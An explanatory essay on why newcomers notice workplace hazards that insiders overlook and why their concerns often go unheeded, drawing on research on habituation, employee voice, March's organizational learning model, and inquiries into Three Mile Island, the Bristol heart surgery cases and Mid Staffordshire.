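# Newcomers' fresh eyes as a safety asset, and why their concerns go unheard

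## What fresh eyes are, and the three steps from noticing to action

People who have just joined a workplace sometimes notice hazards that everyone else there has stopped seeing. For example, a new employee in a shop's stockroom notices in her first week that boxes are stacked in front of the fire exit. Someone left them there during a busy delivery, and her colleagues have walked around them for months. If she asks why they are there, someone may clear the exit, or she may get a shrug. She may also decide not to ask. Her perspective is commonly called fresh eyes, or an outsider's view. She hasn't grown used to the room and had no part in how it got that way, and she may remember how people handled exits in other stockrooms.

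A newcomer is someone who has recently joined a team, organization, shift or site, whether a school-leaver in a first job or a surgeon with twenty years' practice who has just changed hospitals. Newness wears off partly through socialization, the process by which a newcomer learns and takes on a group's norms, routines and assumptions. The organization encourages new people to accept its established ways, and new people look for them because they want to do the job and fit in. Most of what they learn is useful. But an employee who learns to fetch stock quickly also learns to walk around the boxes blocking an exit, and learns without being told that the blocked exit is acceptable.

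### What makes up the outsider's view

Being new to a scene matters because of habituation, in which people pay less attention to something after meeting it repeatedly without harm. In *Reignite the Sparks of Joy Hidden Beneath Your Well Worn Habits*, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) give the example of a bakery, where a person can no longer smell the pastry about twenty minutes after walking in. People stop noticing unpleasant and dangerous things in the same way. *Look Again* (Sharot and Sunstein, 2024), the book behind that article, adds that people get used to dirty air and come to take foolish risks. Habituation can also be fast. *Organizational science and cybersecurity*, a review of research on how employees handle computer security, cites work in which people habituated to security warnings after only a few exposures. This can happen without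 a person ever judging the warning to be harmless.

In the normalization of deviance, a group comes to judge departures from its own safety standard acceptable because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of the booster rockets. Each time, they and their managers had redefined the damage as an acceptable risk.

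According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the official report had led Vaughan to expect calculating managers who broke the rules, but the archives showed her an organization that consistently followed its own decision procedure. *The Normalization of Deviance*, a note from her publisher, the University of Chicago Press, cites the journalist Jerry Useem's interpretation that the insiders believed nothing was wrong and weren't merely acting as if that were so.

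Vaughan's later chapter, *System Effects*, describes how careful people come to hold such a belief. It compares Challenger with Columbia, the shuttle NASA lost in 2003 after foam insulation struck its wing. Sometimes the evidence was mixed, as when a flight with damage was followed by one with less damage or none, which convinced engineers that their fix had worked. Sometimes it was weak, because the circumstances of an incident were so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Eventually it became routine, and engineers took recurring damage as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Every safe return strengthened the belief. The pattern looked deviant to outsiders after the accidents, but they knew the outcome, so their judgment is poor evidence of what an outsider would have seen before a launch.

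Newcomers can help with both habituation and normalization of deviance, but in different ways. Habituated workers do not notice the boxes, and a question may be enough to make them look. At NASA, by Vaughan's account, everyone knew about the O-rings and the foam. A newcomer who points out a known hazard like these tells the group nothing new and is likely to hear that people are aware of it. But the newcomer can offer the judgement of someone who never signed off on the earlier flights and has no past decision to defend.

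That independence is easy to lose. NASA's Flight Readiness Review was an adversarial process meant to test every engineering risk assessment before a launch. But the reviewers relied on the project groups for information and analysis, and they approved the pattern of flying with damage. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. Outsiders who see only evidence that insiders have already interpreted may adopt the insiders' conclusion too.

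The last part of fresh eyes is a standard learned elsewhere. Someone who comes from a shop where the manager checked the exits every morning will find boxes in front of an exit strange, even if nobody in the new place does. Newcomers can keep such a standard long after the room has become familiar. The standard can also mislead them, because a rule that made sense in one plant may be pointless in another. And if everybody in a trade works without a machine guard, a recruit from a rival firm will have learned to see that hazard as normal.

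A newcomer with fresh eyes can notice that something is odd, but knowing whether it is dangerous usually takes knowledge of the work. *New to the job*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, states that workers are as likely to have an accident in their first six months at work as during the rest of their working life, and warns that new starters may not recognise hazards. The accident figure does not measure noticing directly, since people can see a danger and still get hurt doing an unfamiliar task, but it is a good reason not to treat newness as a skill.

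Research on experience has to keep several clocks apart for the same reason. In a study of American miners, Haas, Eiter and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Job, Site, and Industry Experience*, distinguished time in the current job, time at the current mine and time in the mining industry. A miner can have two decades on one of these clocks and a week on another. Familiarity, past decisions, outside standards and expertise therefore combine differently from one person to the next:

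| Person | Unused to the scene | No part in earlier decisions | Standards from elsewhere | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-leaver in a first job | Yes | Yes | No | Low |
| Experienced hire from another firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Long-serving employee back from a year's leave | Partly | No | No | High |
| Inspector on a tenth visit to the same site | No | No, having passed it before | Yes | High |

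### Noticing, speaking and being heeded

For a hazard to be removed, someone has to notice it, that person has to speak up, and somebody has to act.

Researchers call speaking up at work "voice" and distinguish two kinds. Promotive voice suggests improvements, such as a rack by the door to keep deliveries off the floor. Prohibitive voice raises problems, errors or dangers, such as a blocked fire exit. Both challenge the way things are, as *Implicit theories of leadership malleability* points out, but listeners may react to them differently. The management scholars Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh argue, in work summarized by a Hong Kong business school, HKUST (2013), that listeners readily see the good intention behind a suggestion, whereas a report of a problem can sound like complaining and make them defensive. Much of what newcomers notice is of this less welcome kind. They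 can soften a concern into a suggestion or an innocent question, but then listeners may not realize how serious it is.

Whether people take that risk depends partly on psychological safety, the belief that they can speak up, ask questions or admit mistakes in a group without being punished or humiliated. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) defined it for teams as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. She quoted two nurses on different teams at the same hospital. One said that with drugs so toxic "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake, while the other said, "You get put on trial!" Psychological safety is not the same as closeness, since people in a tight-knit group can find it hard to disagree. It seems to matter most for bad news. HKUST reports that when Liang and his co-authors surveyed 239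 employees and their supervisors in China, psychological safety was the strongest predictor of prohibitive voice among the three motives they measured.

Newcomers are at a particular disadvantage here. According to Edmondson, the belief grows out of shared experience, as members see what happens to someone who admits a mistake and draw their conclusions. A person in their first week hasn't seen this happen yet and must guess, or carry over a guess from their last job. HSE lists not wanting to raise concerns, not knowing how to, and being eager to impress workmates and managers among the reasons new workers get hurt.

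Silence means deliberately withholding a concern or idea, so it excludes people who noticed nothing or have nothing to say. Morrison and Milliken (2003), in *Speaking Up, Remaining Silent*, describe it as the safe response, which people choose in many cases. Silence and voice, or speaking up, are only weakly related. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) pooled earlier studies in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* and found an average correlation of −0.15, where perfect opposites would give −1. The new employee in the stockroom could ask five questions in a week and seem outspoken, while keeping the one about the fire exit to herself. Psychological safety relates more strongly to silence, while perceived impact, the sense that speaking will change something, relates more strongly to voice. Removing the fear of punishment may therefore do less to make people speak than showing them that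 somebody acts on what they say.

The last step is being heeded. Researchers usually call this voice endorsement, meaning that a supervisor or group accepts what someone has raised, though the problem may still not be fixed. The night before Challenger's launch, a warning failed at this step, although no newcomer was involved. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had recognized the danger of cold weather and advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F. According to Columbia Magazine, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that the flight was unsafe.

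### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how much the later steps can matter. The share of hazards that a person gets corrected is

share noticed × share of those raised × share of those heeded.

The multiplication is exact if each share counts only the hazards that got through the previous step, and "heeded" means someone fixed the problem. In an example with invented numbers, a site has 100 hazards and two observers.

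- The newcomer notices 60% of the hazards, raises 30% of those and is heeded on 30% of those: 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.054, or 5.4%.
- The veteran notices 30%, raises 40% of those and is heeded on 60% of those: 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.072, or 7.2%.

The newcomer notices twice as many hazards as the veteran but gets fewer fixed. To match the veteran just by noticing more, she would have to notice 80% of the hazards, and even noticing all of them would get only 9% fixed. She could also match the veteran by raising 40% of what she notices instead of 30%, or by getting a hearing on 40% of what she raises. If she raised the same share of the hazards she notices as the veteran does, and got the same hearing, noticing 60% of the hazards would get 14.4% of them all fixed.

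None of this makes the newcomer dispensable. If every hazard she gets corrected is one the veteran would have got corrected anyway, the pair together get 7.2% of hazards corrected. With no overlap, they get 12.6% corrected. Her value to the site depends heavily on whether she notices different hazards from the veteran, which a simple count of hazards noticed does not show.

The arithmetic also leaves out false alarms. A newcomer who mistakes every unfamiliar arrangement for a danger takes up other people's time, and colleagues may listen to her less because she has been wrong before as well as because she is new. The steps also affect one another in practice. Someone whose first two concerns are ignored has reason to keep the third to herself, so newcomers who are rarely heeded can come to speak up less over time.

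Inspection data, hazard-recognition tests and tests on AI models provide evidence mainly about noticing, surveys about speaking up, and group experiments and field data on AI reviewers about whether anyone acts. Accident inquiries and studies of shift changes examine the combined outcome of all three steps. This makes them more directly relevant to safety, but it is often hard to tell from them which steps worked and which failed.

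## Theory: why groups gain from people who have not yet learned their ways

Since at least 1908, sociologists have offered reasons why outsiders notice things that insiders miss. In 1991 the organization theorist James March built a mathematical model in which a group ends up knowing more because some members have not yet adopted its beliefs. None of this work was about workplace hazards, and it rests mostly on general experience or simulation. It explains how fresh eyes could help but doesn't measure how often they do.

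### Strangers and new recruits

The German sociologist Georg Simmel published his essay on the stranger in 1908. His stranger, as WordDisk's *The Stranger (sociology)* summarizes it, "comes today and stays tomorrow", unlike a wanderer who moves on. He takes part in the group's life as a member, but his origins elsewhere keep him at a distance. Simmel thought this position made the stranger objective, because habit, piety and precedent do not bind him and he can judge the group by more general standards. The position is also risky, because in uprisings of all sorts the side under attack has blamed outside agitators. Since the distance comes from the stranger's origins, Simmel's account gives no reason for it to fade as he learns the group's ways.

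In *The Stranger*, the sociologist Alfred Schuetz (1944) took the immigrant as his main case, but he also counted the farmer's son at college and the army recruit. He argued that members of a group rely on recipes for typical situations and don't ask why they work, much as people use a telephone without understanding it. He called this "thinking as usual". The stranger hasn't shared the history that led members to trust these recipes, so he has to examine what they take for granted and find out the reasons for it. Schuetz put more weight on this need for explicit knowledge than on the standards strangers bring from home. He also thought strangers had learned from bitter experience that a normal way of life can fail, and claimed that they often see a crisis coming when insiders miss the symptoms.

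Insiders who regard their own ways as the best possible are astonished when a stranger does not, and they doubt his loyalty. Strangers also make mistakes, such as taking one person's quirk for a custom of the whole group. Schuetz considers the outsider's view temporary, because a stranger who succeeds in understanding the group's ways comes to take them for granted too. *A Study in Xenological Phenomenology* (2021), a rereading of Schuetz's essay, distinguishes being unfamiliar with a group's knowledge from not being accepted by the group, and the two need not end at the same time. A new employee might stop noticing the boxes in front of the fire exit after a month, but wait a year before colleagues take her objections seriously.

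Meryl Reis Louis (1980), in *Surprise and Sense Making*, applied similar ideas to people starting ordinary jobs. Her earlier working paper, *Organizational Entry* (1979), defines three features of the experience:

- Change is a difference that anyone could record, such as a new title or address.
- Contrast is what a particular person notices against the background of earlier settings, so two people who make the same move may notice different things.
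- Surprise is a gap between what someone anticipated and what happened, along with their feelings about it. The anticipation may be unconscious. One recruit had no idea how much windows mattered until after a week in a staff room without any.

When something surprises newcomers, they look for an explanation, choose a response and revise their expectations, so the same thing is less likely to surprise them again. Louis says that coping with such differences and learning how things are done typically takes the first six to ten months. That figure describes adjustment to a job in general, and she had no data on how long people keep noticing hazards.

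Louis was less confident than Schuetz that newcomers see clearly. They lack the history to explain what surprises them and have few colleagues with whom to check their interpretation, so they rely on what they learned elsewhere. They may mistake a temporary arrangement for a permanent one, or a boss's general harshness for personal dislike. Louis's remedy was to give newcomers insiders to talk to. But such an induction may remove a newcomer's correct doubts along with her misunderstandings. A colleague might explain that the boxes will be gone by noon, or that boxes have always stood there and nothing has happened. *Reclaiming the Social in Socialization*, based on 21 interviews in six organizations, found that newcomers who had more help from insiders in interpreting events went on to replicate existing practices, while those who had less relied more on previous experience.

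### March's model of organizational learning

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, was concerned with a general trade-off. Exploitation means using and refining what an organization already knows, and exploration means trying things whose value is uncertain. Exploitation pays sooner and more reliably, so organizations tend to drift towards it and can get stuck with inferior methods. His model of how an organization and its members learn from each other has these parts:

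- **Reality** consists of 30 yes-or-no dimensions, each set at random to +1 or −1.
- **Beliefs**: each of 50 members holds a belief of +1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) on every dimension, also random at the start.
- **The code** is the organization's own set of beliefs, contained in its norms, rules and procedures. It starts at 0 on every dimension.
- **Socialization rate (p1)**: in each period, wherever the code has a position and a member's belief differs from it, the member adopts the code's position with probability p1.
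- **Code learning rate (p2)**: in the same period, the organization may revise the code towards the majority view among its better-informed members, meaning those who match reality on more dimensions than the code does. March calls this learning by the code.
- **Turnover (p3)**: each member leaves with probability p3 per period, and a recruit with random beliefs takes the empty place.
- **Turbulence (p4)**: each dimension of reality flips with probability p4 per period.

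Nobody in the model observes reality. Members copy the code, including its errors, and the code copies the better-informed members, including theirs.

The strength of the majority determines how fast the code changes. On a dimension where the code differs from the majority of the better-informed group, let k be the number in that group who differ from the code minus the number who agree with it. The probability that the code changes in that period is

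1 − (1 − p2)^k.

Suppose the dimension is whether boxes in front of the fire exit are dangerous, and that they are, but the code classes them as acceptable. Of the five members whose beliefs are more accurate overall than the code, four think the boxes are dangerous and one agrees with the code, so k = 4 − 1 = 3. With p2 = 0.5, the code changes with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

In the same period, each of the four dissenters may give in. On average, 0.4 of them still hold out at the end of the period under fast socialization (p1 = 0.9), compared with 3.6 under slow socialization (p1 = 0.1). If the code has not changed and the same five people remain the better-informed group, the chance that dissenters still form a majority of that group is about 0.4% under fast socialization and 95% under slow.

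Under this rule, if only one of the five thinks the boxes are dangerous, the code already matches the majority view and can't change, even though she is right.

### Slow socialization and moderate turnover

March ran each combination of settings 80 times. With fixed membership and an unchanging reality, the members and the code always came to share the same beliefs, some of them false, and then nothing changed. The organization knew more at that point if socialization had been slow than if it had been fast. The best results by far came from slow socialization combined with a code that learned quickly. A member usually gains by adopting the code early, because the code is more accurate than the average member, but the code can improve only by drawing on people who still disagree with it.

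A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average rate. Most of the improvement came from the slow learners, but it mainly increased the fast learners' knowledge. Nobody has an obvious personal reason to learn slowly, so an organization that wants slow learners may not get them if it lets people choose.

Turnover also preserves disagreement. It always lowered individuals' average knowledge, because people who had been there longer knew more. After 20 periods, moderate turnover had improved the code if socialization was fast, but turnover had made it worse if socialization was slow.

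March stressed that recruits help even though they know less, on average, than the people they replace. Most of what old-timers know is already in the code, while what recruits know overlaps with it less and is occasionally better.

A rough calculation shows which recruits can help. Suppose the code is right on 21 of the 30 dimensions. A recruit has a one-in-three chance of being right on each, so she starts with about 10 correct beliefs and has roughly a one-in-100,000 chance of being right on more dimensions than the code. After one period of fast socialization, she differs from the code on only two dimensions on average. Her chance of being right on more dimensions is now about 8%, because a single correct disagreement can be enough. The useful newcomer in this model has learned nearly all of the group's ways but still has a valid objection. This would also explain why turnover does harm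 when socialization is slow, since recruits leave before they know enough to improve the code.

Newcomers matter more when reality changes. With turbulence of 2% per period and no turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance. With 10% turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate. In this model, people who all agree with one another and with the code cannot detect that reality has changed. A plant whose machinery ages while its procedures stay the same is in a similar position.

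### Replications and corrections

March did not publish his program, and Mitomi calls the written model vague (*R program of March's (1991) mutual learning model*). Chanda and Miller (2019) found discrepancies between March's text and the program that generated his results (*Replicating agent-based models*).

The probability that the code changes depends on how people with no opinion are counted. March's text counts everyone in the better-informed group who differs from the code, which seems to include them. In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, Rodan (2005), who had March's original program, counts only the margin between those for and those against. Suppose three of the five think the boxes dangerous, one thinks them fine and one has no opinion. By March's text, k is 4 − 1 = 3, but by Rodan's formula it is 3 − 1 = 2. With p2 at 0.5, the probability that the code changes is 87.5%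 by March's text and 75% by Rodan's formula.

A more substantial correction is that socialization can be too slow. March's simulations left out the slowest and fastest learning rates. Mitomi and Takahashi (2015) added them in *A Missing Piece of Mutual Learning Model of March (1991)* and found that average knowledge peaked at an intermediate rate, because very slow learning often locked the organization in and impeded further learning. At the extreme, members who never learn from the code know no more at the end than they did at the start. The model therefore doesn't support leaving new people without training.

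Rodan's results on turnover broadly agree with March's. In runs of 200 periods, the best turnover rate in a stable world was about 1% of members per period. Compared with no turnover, the best rate raised knowledge by an average of 8% in a stable world and 42% in a changing one. These are presumably points on the knowledge scale, since knowledge without turnover was zero in the changing world. Fast socialization became an advantage once turnover rose above about 3% per period in the stable world, or 10% in the changing one. A period has no fixed length, so an employer can't convert these rates into a number of people to replace each year.

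Rodan also tried letting existing members experiment by changing their beliefs at random, as an alternative to bringing in new people. This worked best when members could question anything, and helped slightly at best when they could experiment only where the code had no position. Rodan suggested asking teams to systematically rediscover things they believe they already know. Newcomers do some of this without being asked whenever they want to know why a settled practice exists.

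### How well the model fits safety

In March's model, members of the organization have no bosses, nothing to fear, and no way to keep a belief to themselves. Speaking, one of the three steps from noticing to action, is therefore automatic.

A simplified version by the physicist Hang-Hyun Jo makes it possible to see what happens when the code rarely learns. Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduces reality to one yes-or-no question. In the simplest case, one member is right, while the code and everyone else are wrong. In each period the code learns from her with probability q, and she adopts the code's belief with probability p. If neither happens, the next period starts from the same position. If she gives in before the code has changed, the correct belief is lost for good. The probability that the whole group ends up right is

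q / (p + q − pq).

Jo's q can stand for speaking and being heeded together. If the member raises her concern in 30% of periods and is heeded in 30% of those, q is 0.09. Both percentages are the ones used for the newcomer in the earlier worked example.

| Chance per period that the code learns from her (q) | Group ends up right, slow socialization (p = 0.1) | Group ends up right, fast socialization (p = 0.9) |
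|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 91% | 53% |
| 0.09 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 1% |

Slow socialization helps in every row, but it can't make up for an organization that almost never listens. The rows also show only eventual outcomes, and a fire may start while the one person who is right is still waiting to be heard. The formula leaves out group size, so in it one correct member converts five thousand people as easily as five. In experiments, however, real groups have ignored useful knowledge that newcomers brought.

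The assumption that the code learns from whoever is right is harder to defend. Real organizations have to guess who is right from results, rank or length of service, and results can mislead before an accident. Anyone who had objected to flying the shuttle with damaged O-rings would have looked wrong after every safe landing.

Rodan tested what happens when the code learns from people chosen by seniority instead of knowledge. In a stable world, using seniority some of the time did little harm, because long-serving members knew more. In a changing world, knowledge fell steadily as seniority counted for more. When seniority alone decided, the organization learned nothing. Knowledge also dropped steeply in a changing world when the code could learn from people whose knowledge was no better than the code's, so giving everyone an equal say would not solve the problem within this model.

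March's scoring gives all 30 dimensions equal weight, and a member influences the code only if her overall score is high enough. A newcomer who is right about the fire exit but wrong about much else has no influence, although on a real site that one belief could matter more than the other 29 together.

The assumption that recruits hold random beliefs is also generous. March warned that turnover would be much less useful if new hires' beliefs were already close to the code. A firm that hires only from a trade where nobody uses machine guards could replace half its staff without anyone objecting to the missing guards.

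## Accident and inquiry records: newcomers who saw the problem

In real accidents, newcomers have had to speak up and win arguments, which nobody has to do in March's model. Official inquiries have reconstructed some of these episodes in detail. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a supervisor arriving for the next shift apparently had a leak stopped within about 20 minutes. At a hospital in Bristol, a new anaesthetist was worried almost as soon as he started in 1988, but the hospital did not bring in outside reviewers until 1995.

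### Three Mile Island

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 in Unit 2, the newer of two reactors at a plant in Pennsylvania. Two inquiries followed. A commission reported to President Carter, and the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin and his team wrote the Rogovin report (1980) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

A reactor of this kind keeps its cooling water under high pressure so the water stays liquid well above its usual boiling point. When the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped, the pressure rose and a relief valve opened to lower it. The reactor shut down within seconds and the pressure fell. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The fuel still needed that water because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown.

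A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve's control mechanism had power. The light went out when the power went off, whether or not the valve had moved, so the valve seemed to have closed.

The crew also relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank attached to the cooling circuit that keeps the pressure steady. A high level there normally means that the reactor has plenty of water. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The level rose while the reactor was losing water. Operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. So when emergency pumps started automatically and the level kept rising, the crew cut back the flow. They still believed that the reactor had too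 much water, although the low pressure was inconsistent with that.

One set of sensors did give a sign that the valve was open. They measured the temperature of the pipe leading away from it, which heats up when the valve is open. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, asked for the readings, but according to the President's Commission he and his crew discounted them. Written procedure treated anything above 200°F as a sign of an open valve, but the crew were used to readings of about 200°F because a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident. They also expected the pipe to be hot for a while after the valve had opened.

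Brian Mehler, another shift supervisor, came in at about 6 a.m. to relieve Zewe. He compared the temperatures of the pipes and concluded that the relief valve was leaking. At about 6:18 he had someone close the block valve, a backup in the same line. Comparing one pipe with its neighbours was a good test because it did not depend on what the crew had come to regard as a normal reading.

By then the leak was more than two hours old. The President's Commission judged that the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience for the plant's owner if the operators had realized that the valve was stuck and closed the backup, or had just left the emergency pumps running. Closing the backup valve at 6:18 stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water. Nobody then asked how long the stuck valve had been open or how much water had escaped. The core went on overheating, and engineers who examined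 it years later found that about half of it had melted. The Commission's account of the day also appears in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a web page by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

Mehler may not deserve the credit. Edward Frederick, an operator who had been on duty from the start, said he and his colleagues closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. The President's Commission also heard that a representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked, on a conference call at around that time, whether the block valve was shut. The Commission did not settle who was responsible for the closure. If Mehler or the manufacturer's representative prompted it, the idea came from someone who had taken no part in the previous two hours' decisions.

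Several other people came into the same control room that morning, which allows a rough comparison. Ken Bryan, called over from Unit 1, noticed that the backup pumps were running but closed valves in the emergency feedwater lines kept any water from reaching the steam generators. The President's Commission regarded it as disputed who found this, and thought the delay had little effect on the outcome. George Kunder and Joseph Logan, two managers new to Unit 2, did less well, hampered by their unfamiliarity with it. Kunder noticed the central clue, a high water level combined with low pressure, and later testified that it had struck him as very unusual, but he could not explain it.

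None of these four had made the crew's early decisions. Mehler also knew which readings to ask for and what they meant, and as a supervisor he could have the valve closed without persuading anyone senior to him. Kunder and Logan had authority but not his familiarity with the unit. The comparison suggests that an expert new to the situation is more useful than a manager new to the plant, but it involves only four people, and Mehler arrived later than Kunder, when the crew had already tried many other things.

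### Bristol: six years of warnings

Stephen Bolsin had expertise too, but he needed other people to act. He started as a consultant anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary on 1 September 1988. A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy later examined the hospital's heart surgery on children between 1984 and 1995 and published its findings in the Bristol Inquiry's *Final Report*. Bolsin was concerned at once about how long the operations took and how long children spent on bypass, with a machine doing the work of the heart and lungs. He was comparing the operations with those he had seen at the Brompton Hospital in London.

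One chapter, Bristol Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns*, lists whom he told. These are some of the entries:

| When | Whom Bolsin approached | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1989 | Cedric Prys-Roberts, professor of anaesthesia | Advised him to keep a record |
| Summer 1990 | Brian Williams, head of the anaesthesia division | Later stated that Bolsin had no data at the time |
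| August 1990 | John Roylance, the general manager, by letter | Telephoned him about a different point in the letter |
| October 1991 | Prys-Roberts again, now with data | Advised him to go on keeping accurate records, and agreed to speak informally to Roylance |
| November 1993 | John Vann Jones, clinical director of cardiac services | Questioned some figures and asked him to check them |
| December 1993 | Jane Ashwell, a doctor at the Department of Health | Spoke and wrote to Bristol's professor of surgery |
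| July 1994 | Peter Doyle, also at the Department of Health | Filed the data without looking at it, but wrote to ask whether Bristol was dealing with the problem |

The letter of August 1990 shows how a concern can get lost without anyone rejecting it. In it, Bolsin objected to a statement in the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust, and also wrote that deaths of babies having open-heart surgery there were among the highest in the country. He expected this to count as raising a concern, but Roylance and the chair of the hospital's medical committee both read the letter as being about the application.

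Bolsin told the inquiry that James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons, then called him in and rebuked him for taking information to "outsiders", including the general manager. Wisheart said no such meeting took place. Williams recalled that the letter had annoyed Wisheart, and that colleagues disliked how Bolsin had raised the issue but supported his efforts to get proper data. According to Bolsin, a senior colleague advised him in 1991 to keep his head down. That July he drafted meeting minutes in which he wrote that mortality had been thought to be "reaching crisis proportions". A fellow anaesthetist told him not to produce such minutes again.

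In July 1992 Bolsin and Andrew Black, a university anaesthetist, began to tabulate the results for 233 children who had open-heart surgery in 1991 and 1992. They found worryingly high mortality in three heart conditions. Bolsin did not want to tell the surgeons about the project because he thought they might limit his access to data. According to Bristol Inquiry evidence, the professor of surgery, John Farndon, believed that everyone should have known about the audit before it started. The secrecy had drawbacks. Some of the figures Bolsin showed Vann Jones contained an error, for which Bolsin eventually apologized to Roylance, and a day or two after Bolsin's visit, Wisheart brought Vann Jones figures of his own. Wisheart said that he first heard of Bolsin's audit in February 1995.

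Even people who had data and a chance to present it sometimes failed to do so. At a special meeting in January 1994, Bolsin presented nothing. Another anaesthetist, Stephen Pryn, tried to check the surgeons' results against his own rough notes, but he mixed up two age groups and sat down after colleagues told him that his data must be rubbish. In April a senior anaesthetist arranged a private dinner with Wisheart so that Bolsin and the professor of cardiac surgery, Gianni Angelini, could discuss their worries, but when he asked whether there were any concerns, neither man answered. Three days later Wisheart told the hospital's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children.

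The last warning came in January 1995, when the other surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, was due to operate on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday. Angelini tried to have the operation postponed. At a meeting the evening before, the doctors agreed there was no clinical reason not to go ahead, since Dhasmana's results for that operation in children of Joshua's age were within the acceptable range. Bolsin dissented for what Wisheart remembered as "institutional reasons", not on clinical grounds. Joshua died after the surgery.

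Two outside specialists visited in February. One, the surgeon Marc de Leval, later told the inquiry that the data were weak but that there was a problem with outcomes, which the surgeons had been slow to confront. The hospital then agreed to postpone complex operations until a new surgeon arrived and to send urgent cases elsewhere. Wisheart was to stop operating on children, except former patients whose parents asked for him.

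### How much Bolsin's newness explains

Others saw the problem too, and people outside the hospital had criticized the unit before the newcomer arrived. In 1986 Andrew Henderson, a Welsh professor, wrote that it was widely regarded as the worst in the country for quality. Prys-Roberts told the inquiry that all the cardiac anaesthetists had expressed concerns at some stage. The unit's own annual report for 1989/90 gave a death rate of 37.5% for children under one, compared with 18.8% nationally. The report circulated inside the hospital, where nobody was obliged to respond to it.

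Insiders did not agree on what the numbers meant. Wisheart attributed the gap to a small number of complex operations. The number of cases was also small enough for the death rate to swing. According to tables from the hospital, mortality among babies having open-heart surgery was 32.2% over 1984–1989, fell to 12.8% in 1990 and was back at 30% in 1991. Vaughan described similarly mixed evidence at NASA.

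Bolsin's experience at the Brompton gave him a reason to doubt such explanations, and he could still use it as a standard when he was no longer new. He had been at Bristol for nearly four years when he and Black began their count, but his influence did not grow with his time there. By October 1991 he was national audit co-ordinator for his specialty, so nobody could dismiss him as a beginner.

People who heard concerns also changed what they asked for. Norman Halliday, the medical secretary of the body that oversaw specialist units like Bristol's, said that he could not take Henderson's complaint further because it came without evidence. In 1992 he received Bristol's death rates, but said that figures in isolation were of little value and that nobody had told him they showed a problem. The Bristol Inquiry pointed out this contrast. A newcomer facing this needs to present the concern and the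 data together to someone who accepts responsibility for acting on them.

### Mid Staffordshire: trainees as a source of warning

The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) examined the hospital at Stafford, where patients suffered appalling care between 2005 and 2008. Chris Turner, an emergency doctor, arrived there in October 2007. Although formally a trainee, he had more than 15 years' training and was in the final year of his specialty. He told the inquiry that he had found the emergency department "an absolute disaster", far below the standard of the one in Stoke where he had been working a few weeks earlier. Managers threatened to fire nurses if patients waited more than four hours. When he asked about national guidance on head injuries, which his previous hospital followed, colleagues said they didn't believe in it.

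Turner thought the staff knew how hard their work had become but not how far standards had slipped, because the decline had been so gradual. Nuffield Trust's *10 years on* (2023) recalls his description of the department as "immune to the sound of pain". His account is close to a textbook description of habituation, but it is one man's interpretation of what his colleagues noticed.

He raised his concerns with his educational supervisor without result. The Healthcare Commission, then the national regulator of hospitals, responded only to his third telephone call. In June 2008 he completed a survey form for the deanery, the regional body in charge of doctors' training. Its acting head, Elizabeth Hughes, took the form seriously and pressed the hospital for an action plan. But she left his concerns out of her annual report to the national training regulator, which then approved the deanery without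 conditions about Stafford.

Turner was right about the department. In May 2008 the Healthcare Commission's inspectors found one emergency consultant where the professional college recommended at least four, and receptionists deciding how urgently patients needed treatment. But the Commission had opened its investigation in March because of high death rates and public complaints, and the inquiry gave most of the credit for exposing the hospital to a determined group of patients and relatives. Turner stayed on, and by late 2009 he was the department's clinical lead and was trying to change its culture, according to BBC News' *Stafford Hospital inquiry*.

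The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry concluded that trainees are "invaluable eyes and ears". It reasoned that they are "perhaps more likely" than established staff to notice unacceptable practices because they come without preconceptions and a bad local culture is unlikely to affect them immediately. It recommended protecting them from any adverse consequences of raising concerns.

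The "perhaps" is justified because the inquiry's evidence is mixed. Other trainees' survey answers had suggested that training at Stafford was good. Hughes said that trainees often doubt such surveys are anonymous and fear for their careers. She also speculated that Turner might have supervised the more junior doctors well. So their favourable answers could reflect either fear or a decent experience in a bad department.

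At least two long-serving staff also noticed the problems, and the obstacles they faced came afterwards. Dr Daggett, a consultant at the hospital since 1982, wrote to management from 2001 to 2008 about staffing and the care of emergency patients. He mostly received courteous replies that defended the leadership. Verghese Cheeran David, a surgeon, said of the failings that "we all saw it coming", and admitted that he had taken the path of least resistance as he neared retirement.

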